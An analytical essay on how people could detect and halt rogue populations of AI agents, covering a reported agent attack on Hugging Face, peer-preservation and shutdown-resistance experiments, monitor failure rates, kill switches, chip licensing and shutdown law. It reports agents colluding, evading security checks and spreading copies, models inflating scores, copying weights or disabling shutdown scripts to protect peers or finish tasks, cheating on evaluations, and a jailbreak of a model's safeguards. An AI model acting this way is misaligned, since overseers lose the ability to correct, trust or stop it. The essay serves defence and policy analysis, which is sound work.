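Two RAND papers also favour preparing for a wide range of outcomes. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's AI strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI development takes.

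Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out how people would detect a rogue population of agents, confirm what it was and coordinate between countries. Those may be the hardest parts of stopping copies on machines their developer doesn't control. Palisade's Qwen agent left copies in four countries within hours, and a shutdown ordered in one country would have left the copies in the other three running.

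## Would other AI systems help to stop them?

Some people expect a balance of power in which AI systems working for others hold a hostile population in check. The defending systems would need to be capable enough to counter the copies, numerous enough to protect whatever the copies might attack, and willing to act against them. Willingness is the hardest to measure, and the July attack is an awkward first case because the same model worked on both sides.

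### One model on both sides

About 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, but Sol was not a version trained to comply with any request.

METR doesn't say how many of the tens of thousands of agents ran Sol, so the 5% doesn't show how readily Sol agents joined. Its other figures allow a rough comparison. A search for agents that had used the message board found 1,196 transcripts, 122 of them from Sol agents. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran Sol, that is 35 agents, or just under 30% of the Sol agents on the board. The same calculation gives about 60% for OpenAI's internal prototype. Sol agents may have been more reluctant to join, or their runs may have ended sooner. Either way, having a second model on the board did not act as a check, because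 the Sol agents that stayed out of the attack didn't warn anybody.

METR's investigators then relied on Sol to analyse the attack, despite its errors and its tendency to see events as the July agents had. Sol agents, often directing teams of other Sol agents, wrote well over a thousand pages. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. It also worries that reading about agents that colluded could have made collusion more salient to Sol, making Sol more likely to mislead the investigators.

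METR already knew that Sol often cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated the model in June, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to a July 2026 article in eWeek.

Even so, METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without AI. With Sol's help, the investigators traced the attack from agent to agent, followed the spread of new ideas across the board and searched every transcript for agents that had thought of warning a human. Sol also found many examples of agents planning to get round automated security checks. That makes a wholesale cover-up by Sol unlikely, but it could still have left out a few important things.

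The study cost $400,000 in model time, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, a similar study of 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. A large company could afford that after a serious incident, but not every day.

Sol also had an easier job than a guard would have during an attack. The July agents had stopped running, so none of them could send Sol a message, and the investigators could check some of its findings against the board. Agents in a live attack could try to recruit the guard, as they recruited each other.

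### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

Several experiments test what a model does when its honest work would lead to another agent's shutdown. Potter and colleagues studied eight models from six developers in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). Their follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six scenarios in detail.

In one scenario, an agent at a fictional company marks 20 answers by another agent. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below 80%, and the answers are bad enough to fail. In another, the agent has to delete files from a server that will soon close, and one of the files contains the other agent's weights. Nobody asks the agent to protect the other agent, which it knows only from a memory file that records how well the two cooperated in 47 rounds of economic games.

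All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown setting or copying its weights to another server, at rates of up to 99%. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some that had not. Many companies now have one agent supervise others. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) points out that such supervisors may give inaccurate reports if they expect a bad review to lead to a shutdown.

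*Peer preservation in LLMs*, by another group, repeated part of the study with five of the models. It reports that most of the effects went in the same direction but often differed in size. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points away. Potter and colleagues also got different numbers when they reran Gemini with their own unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

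The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. This looks more like general leniency towards colleagues than solidarity among AI systems. That is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but a lenient monitor can still let a dangerous agent keep running.

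### How artificial the tests are

In the file-deletion scenario, the basic instructions don't forbid making a backup, and a careful human administrator might also save an 820-gigabyte file before wiping the only disk that holds it. In one published run, Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the weights to another server and disclosed this in its final report, saying it wanted "to preserve continuity". Making a copy and openly reporting it is disobedient at worst, and hardly a conspiracy. Fortune also reports work at Google DeepMind that traced earlier results on self-preservation largely to the wording of the prompts.

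In the follow-up paper, researchers tested several of these objections. They added explicit orders not to move files, used real company names and ran the agents in ordinary coding tools. They replaced the record of games with friendly chats about topics such as weather and travel. They also replaced the weights with a customer database that the company no longer needed, to see whether models would save anything that looked valuable. They concluded that models resist the shutdown of other models even against users' instructions.

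In 16 runs in the coding tools, agents realised that part of the set-up was fake when they inspected the supposed weights and found a file made up almost entirely of zeros. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but an agent that suspects it is being tested may still act differently from one that believes real weights are at stake.

A bigger limitation is that the other agent had done nothing seriously wrong. It had lost money, given poor answers or been stored on an old server. The closest thing to misconduct was a set of answers that the researchers had labelled harmful for the test. A model that protects an underperforming agent might still report one that was attacking a hospital. A more relevant experiment would give the guard clear evidence of harm and an easy way to report it, while the other agent asked the guard to keep quiet.

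Potter and colleagues measured score inflation by comparing each model's marks with those it gave when nobody had mentioned a shutdown. The results suggest that, as a simple precaution, defenders could ask a model what an agent did without saying that the answer will decide whether the agent keeps running. This might work for routine checks, but a capable model would probably guess the consequences during an obvious attack.

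In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the job outright, on the grounds that shutting down the other agent was unethical. An operator can see a refusal and turn to another model, whereas a falsely high score may go unnoticed. But finding a replacement takes time, as Hugging Face discovered in July, when its commercial models refused for a different reason.

### What AI did for Hugging Face

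Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Agents running the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to test a capable model of their own before they need it.

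GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the unreleased OpenAI prototype that most of the attackers ran. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But reconstructing an attack from a log is easier than finding a new way into a system, so a somewhat weaker model was good enough.

Keeping the agents out would have been harder, because Hugging Face would have had to find the weaknesses in its own software before the agents did. A stronger model would have helped more with that. The company's AI detected the intrusion, but only after the agents had reached several of its computing clusters.

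The strongest models are often unavailable for this kind of work. SC Media reports that OpenAI and Anthropic limit their most capable hacking models to approved users, and quotes a security specialist who still uses Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Approval programmes should help organisations that join before an attack, but those that apply during one may get access too late.

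Loosening the filters for everyone would help attackers too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Hugging Face benefited from the model's lack of refusals, but criminals could as well.

### A lead of six or seven months

The best closed models are ahead of any model a criminal or an escaped agent can download. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models,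 so they don't show that the gap has grown since July.

If hacking ability improved as fast as METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every four months, a lead of six to seven months would let defenders' agents complete tasks about three times as long as the hostile copies could. When the copies run an open-weight model and defenders can use the newest closed one, defenders could find and fix many flaws months before the copies could find them.

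Much of the lead can disappear before a fix reaches users. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January that open-weight models won't be able to find until mid-July. A browser that updates itself within weeks will have the fix by then, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year may still be vulnerable.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. In a test that Epoch AI reported on 29 October, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. With flaws like these, a defender's lead may end on the day the fix becomes public.

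The attackers have the lead if the hostile copies are the newest model. That was largely the case in July, as it is in Cotra's scenario of a hidden group inside an AI company. The company could still use older models as guards, but the guards would be less capable than the copies. If the newest weights were stolen, defenders who relied on open-weight models might need half a year or more to catch up, though other leading developers could have a comparable model sooner.

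The defenders' position would then improve over time as long as the copies could not improve their model or switch to another. But copies that run open-weight models can download each new release and give it their notes, so they would keep improving, though they would stay roughly six or seven months behind the best closed models.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that models with strong hacking abilities can bring huge gains to both. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which gives the rest of the world little time to fix its software. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries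 (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

At present, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when the target is slow to install fixes. It is more likely to favour defenders that control their own software and have access to the best models, since they can search for flaws before releasing it. A company like OpenAI is therefore much better placed to defend itself than a small hospital.

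Having more defending agents helps less than the comparison of total compute suggests. A thousand extra agents could find more flaws and read more logs, but they couldn't install updates on computers whose owners don't let them in. Defenders have to protect a very large number of machines, because hostile copies need only one neglected machine to get started.

### What different developers add

Guards that share the attackers' weights are likely to share their faults. If a type of attack looks harmless to one copy, it will probably look harmless to the copy checking its work. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) notes that some automated audits already use an auditor from the same model family as the model being audited.

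Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks. If a second monitor is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, 10% still get through. If the second monitor comes from another developer and also misses 10%, but its mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. Real monitors will fall somewhere between these cases. For example, if 2% of attacks fool every available model and the other mistakes are independent, two monitors together miss about 2.7%, and adding more models can't bring that below 2%.

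Models differ in how often they protect other agents, which could help defenders. The replication of Potter and colleagues' study found that more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect other agents more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected other agents less than smaller ones did. Defenders could test several models in advance and choose one that reliably reports dangerous behaviour, even if most do not.

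A different company's model may not behave any better. All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected other agents at least some of the time. The July attack provides little evidence either way, because both models in it came from OpenAI. It is unclear whether another company's agents would have joined the message board, ignored it or reported it.

The best guard from another developer may also be weaker than a copy of the model it has to watch, and so miss attacks that the copy would have understood. A company could use both, with the copy explaining complicated actions and the outside model checking the explanations. The company would then have to give a competitor's model access to some of its most sensitive research, or run an open-weight model, which may be months behind, on its own machines.

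## Who can order a halt, and what would it cost?

A guard that detects hostile copies can report them, but someone who controls the model, the machines or the accounts, or who has legal authority, has to stop them. Each of these people can reach only some of the copies and has reasons to hesitate.

### Developers, cloud companies and customers

The developer of a closed model can cut off every customer at once because every copy runs on servers the developer owns or rents. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about two of its models at 5:21 pm Washington time. By 12:25 the next morning, Kahn (2026) had reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both were off. The halt took at most about seven hours, including the time Anthropic took to decide how to comply.

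Developers may find it harder to halt the copies they run themselves than the copies their customers use. Customers reach a model through a few gateways, whereas a developer's own researchers may have many versions running on many machines. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of one model family. No developer can halt copies that run elsewhere on stolen or openly published weights.

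A developer also needs a reason to use the switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic's monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught 8 every time, caught 12 only sometimes and missed 20 every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched.

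A cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes, and a data-centre operator can cut the power, whatever model is running. But neither usually knows what a customer's agents are doing, so both depend on a warning from someone else. The customer may also move to another host. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler was back online with another company about five weeks later. Copies of a large model need scarce chips, so a new host would be harder to find than it was for Parler.

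Customers can stop their own agents fastest. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can only block credentials that the customer knows about, and the July agents found and created their own. A customer's switch also doesn't stop the same model from working for someone else.

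### A licence for every chip

Chip makers have no comparable switch for chips they have already sold. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said so in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that building one in would help hackers and hostile governments.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had proposed something close to this in 2024. Under its "operating licence", a chip would work only with valid authorisation. A licensing authority would use a secret digital key to sign a short message naming the chip and an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and stop, or slow down, once the date had passed. Copies running on the chip could not forge a new licence without the key, however good they were at hacking other systems, but they might attack the check itself or the people who held the key.

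Licence length determines how quickly such a system could halt chips. If licences last 30 days and chips renew them on different dates, a chip runs for another 15 days on average after the authority stops renewing. A population of agents that doubles every 5 days would grow eightfold in that time. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but then a fault at the authority lasting more than a day would stop every licensed chip in the world.

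The lock would also be missing from chips already in use. If every new chip had it from now on and total computing capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, unlocked chips would provide about 29% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. Even as their share fell, they could still run millions of agents, as they can today.

Axios reports that versions of the technology exist. Phones, for example, already check digital signatures before they run software. Axios also reports that CNAS thinks these versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that can help data-centre operators confirm where their chips are. The software could help find a rogue population's machines, but it can't turn them off.

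Deciding who would control the lock is harder than building it. CNAS says countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had the lock. But few governments would want another country to be able to stop their data centres. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips could be disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied. If the US government alone controlled the lock, it could halt copies in many countries, but other countries would have a strong reason to buy or build chips without it.

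### How the US government used its switch

The order of 12 June shows that a government can already restrict access to AI models without special hardware. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government told the company to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

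Neither model had gone rogue. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect. The government kept Fable from everyone for nearly three weeks, while foreigners could still use Kimi to do what had apparently prompted the order.

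Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it awkward that a company would advertise a model as exceptionally dangerous and then say a bypass revealed nothing special. Both claims can be true if the bypass unlocked only a small part of what the model could do, as Anthropic says it did. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

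The legal basis was an export-control power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had stretched a law about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

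This power is poorly suited to stopping a rogue population. It controls who can access a model, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept running both models, including any hidden copies. It also gives the US government no direct control over a foreign developer or over already downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Governments can also ask a company to restrict a model instead of ordering it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A request is quicker to make than an order and leaves the company nothing to challenge in court.

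### What the law already requires

As of December 2026, the laws in force mostly concern incident reporting. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. This is the closest these laws come to a general shutdown power, but it is designed for models on the EU market, not for copies inside a company that hasn't released them.

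A separate article of the Act requires AI systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, to have a stop button or a similar procedure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems, in many cases until December 2027, so they can't be counted on to have one yet.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which matters because the July agents mostly ran on an unreleased model. The law gives California no power to order a shutdown. An earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut their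 models down fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

Britain and China have announced intentions but no duties. On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In the same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

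Companies' promises are also voluntary. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious misuse and computing power for joint research. None of these promises gives the government a right to halt a model, and the companies can change their own limits. OpenAI has a more specific rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can rule out a real emergency, but OpenAI enforces it itself.

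### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would make rules that require these companies to:

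- be able to stop the system running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down;
- report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitor, and a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If the department decides that such an incident has occurred, it could order anything from suspending a few accounts to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

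That fine may be too small to deter the largest developers. It comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that takes in more than that from one system would lose more by switching it off than by paying. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the stronger threat.

Requiring companies to have a switch would change little at those like Anthropic and OpenAI, which showed in June and July that they could already halt their models. The power to make them use the switch would be new, and it would come with a published definition of an emergency, which the June order lacked.

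But the definition leaves out most of what happened in July. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July agents were taking part in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so its drafters probably didn't have that case in mind.

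A government lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company. OpenAI could reply that the exemption covers any structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. The department could extend the bill to unreleased models, because the bill lets it update by rule which companies and systems are covered. But the bill doesn't let it change the definition of an incident in the same way, so the exemption for tests would remain.

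The 15-day deadline is also long. If OpenAI had recognised the network scan of 27 June as a reportable incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents first took data from Hugging Face.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast, but it was still in committee at the end of November. The introduced version of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of the rival bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

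*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes two more proposals. The AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in September, would have required developers to install a way for humans to shut their systems down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for identifying agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. These standards would help cloud providers and customers, who often can't tell whose agents they are dealing with.

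Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks this attention to kill switches is misplaced. According to Giella, he believes that agents can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The July incident mostly supports his priorities, since OpenAI took far longer to recognise the problem than to stop it. But monitoring only helps if somebody acts on the alarm. On 27 June, the people who received an alarm decided to carry on, and no outside authority could have overruled them.

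### What a sudden halt does

On Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide because of a problem with old network equipment. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the halt delayed more than 10,000 flights and that officials saw no sign of a cyberattack. According to Scripps News' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026), officials ordered the halt as a precaution and expected schedules to recover fully only by the end of Sunday.

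Lifting the order took one decision, but airlines then had to get crews and aircraft back to where the schedule needed them. Airways Magazine's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop; Duffy Cites Legacy Network Problems* also reported, when departures resumed, that the recovery depended on crews. Even a short halt can therefore disrupt people for days, and the official who orders it has only limited control over how long that lasts.

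A software failure in July 2024 was worse. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The crashed machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

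The June halt of Fable 5 did far less harm because the model was three days old. Forrester's *Total Recall* says most businesses had probably not yet built it into anything important, and warns that the next suspension may be different. Anthropic's other models also kept working, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before. A halt of all a developer's models, a year after customers had come to rely on them, would be more like the CrowdStrike failure.

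A simple calculation shows how this dependence delays a decision. Suppose that a halt costs C, that doing nothing in a real emergency costs L, and that the halt would prevent the whole of that loss. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, halting is worth it when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

As a hypothetical example, if an emergency would cost $50 billion and a halt costs $1 billion, an official should act once the probability of the emergency reaches 2%. If customers' dependence has raised the cost of a halt to $10 billion, the official should wait until the probability reaches 20%. Demanding ten times as much confidence is reasonable in the second case, but gathering the evidence takes time, during which the copies can spread or become harder to remove.

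Officials may wait even longer than the formula recommends, because people can see the cost of an unnecessary halt and know whom to blame, but can't see a disaster that a halt prevented. Officials would also be wrong to ignore the effect of waiting. While a population is growing, L grows with it, so the threshold falls each day.

Whoever can order a halt would probably do so sooner if it were less disruptive. The U.S. House bill asks the department to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version. Mishcon de Reya advises businesses to identify which processes depend on a single AI provider and to have an alternative ready. Each business that does this protects itself and makes a halt less disruptive. Gruetzemacher expects circuit-breakers for accidents to be politically easy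 even now.

An earlier version from the same developer is a convenient backup, but it may have learned the same behavior, and agents running two different OpenAI models cooperated in July. A model from another company is a safer backup if customers have tested it beforehand.

### Do models accept shutdown and refuse unlawful orders?

A halt would be easier to carry out if the copies accepted being switched off. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models accept shutdown in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), one of the experiments Gruetzemacher cites as a reason to prepare for a loss of control. They gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that a script was about to shut the computer down. Several models sometimes disabled the script to finish the problems, even when told not to interfere. In the most extreme case, a model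 did so in 97% of runs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then looked at why, and found that the resistance disappeared when they told models clearly that a shutdown took priority over finishing the task. A strong wish to survive is therefore unlikely to explain the original result. The finding is less reassuring for anyone who has to stop a large population of agents, because the people who write an agent's instructions often don't think about shutdown, and an agent told to persist may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle.

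Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, would make accepting shutdown a firm rule and require a model to fail a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so nobody can yet test whether models trained on it would comply.

Until such rules have passed hard tests, it seems safer to put the switch where agents can't reach it. The models in Palisade's experiment could disable the shutdown script because it was on the same computer they were using. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents sent every request through a gateway outside their machines, so halting them didn't require their cooperation. This protection fails if the agents gain control of the system that contains the switch, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of its research network.

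Whether models refuse unlawful orders matters most when the person giving those orders is also the one who can order a halt. In an experiment reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people who would earn more by overstating a die roll could instruct either another person or a language model to report it for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the human agents did not fully comply, but the models usually did. Explicitly banning misreporting made the models more honest, and a specific ban worked better than a general appeal to ethics.

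The lies were small, involved small sums, and came from models that are now old. A current model might cheat on a die roll and still refuse to help arrest a judge. But the comparison with people is worrying, because human reluctance has made it risky for rulers to give unlawful orders. A ban in the instructions is also a weak safeguard against a commander who writes them.

A developer can refuse to let its models be used for certain purposes. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic would not permit its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Mishcon de Reya, the defence secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's directive could not be enforced, finding that the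 government seemed to be punishing the company.

### Who checks the person at the switch?

The June order came a few months after that dispute. The two may be unrelated, but the government gave no public reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. A government that can halt dangerous copies can also halt a critic's product, or the AI systems that a rival company, a court or an opposition party relies on, while keeping its own agents running.

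Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would cover how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make it easier to recognise a weak reason for a halt, but it would be more credible if the companies subject to it weren't writing it.

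Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a halt. The secretary would then have to report the order to Congress and verify through an audit or inspection that the company had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and could treat the request as refused if it got no answer within five days. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

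The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it. This is reasonable if the copies are dangerous, since they can spread a long way in five days. But if the order is an abuse, the company's customers lose the system for at least that long, and the official who issued it is the first to review it. The consultation is also a weak check, because the secretary needs nobody's agreement and the president can fire all three officials. Under the bill, nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, so journalists might learn little about why the order was made.

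Shared authorisation would be stronger. The organisation that manages the internet's naming system can use its most important digital key only when at least three of seven designated people take part. A chip-licensing authority or a national shutdown office could work the same way.

Suppose each key holder would approve a justified halt 90% of the time and an abusive one 10% of the time. If the holders decide independently, requiring different numbers of them gives quite different results:

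| Approvals needed | Justified halt goes ahead | Abusive halt goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree is better than relying on one, because a single mistaken or absent holder can't block a justified halt and a single corrupt holder can't order an abusive one. Requiring all five almost rules out abuse but blocks two in five justified halts. This assumes the holders are independent. If one president appoints all five and they always vote together, the results are the same as with a single holder. It would make more sense to divide the keys among, say, a regulator, a judge, a technical body and officials from both main parties.

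Getting three approvals takes time, and July's agents needed less than a day to go from their first data at Hugging Face to administrator access on several of its clusters. One way to combine speed with shared control would be to let a single official order a halt that expires after 48 hours unless a majority of the key holders or a court extends it. Restarting the copies early could also require a majority, so that a captured official couldn't turn them back on alone. A 48-hour halt ordered in the early hours of 11 July would have covered the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. During a coup, 48 hours would also be long enough for a leader to switch off the systems that courts and opponents relied on, which is a good reason to let courts and opponents run backups that the same official can't switch off.
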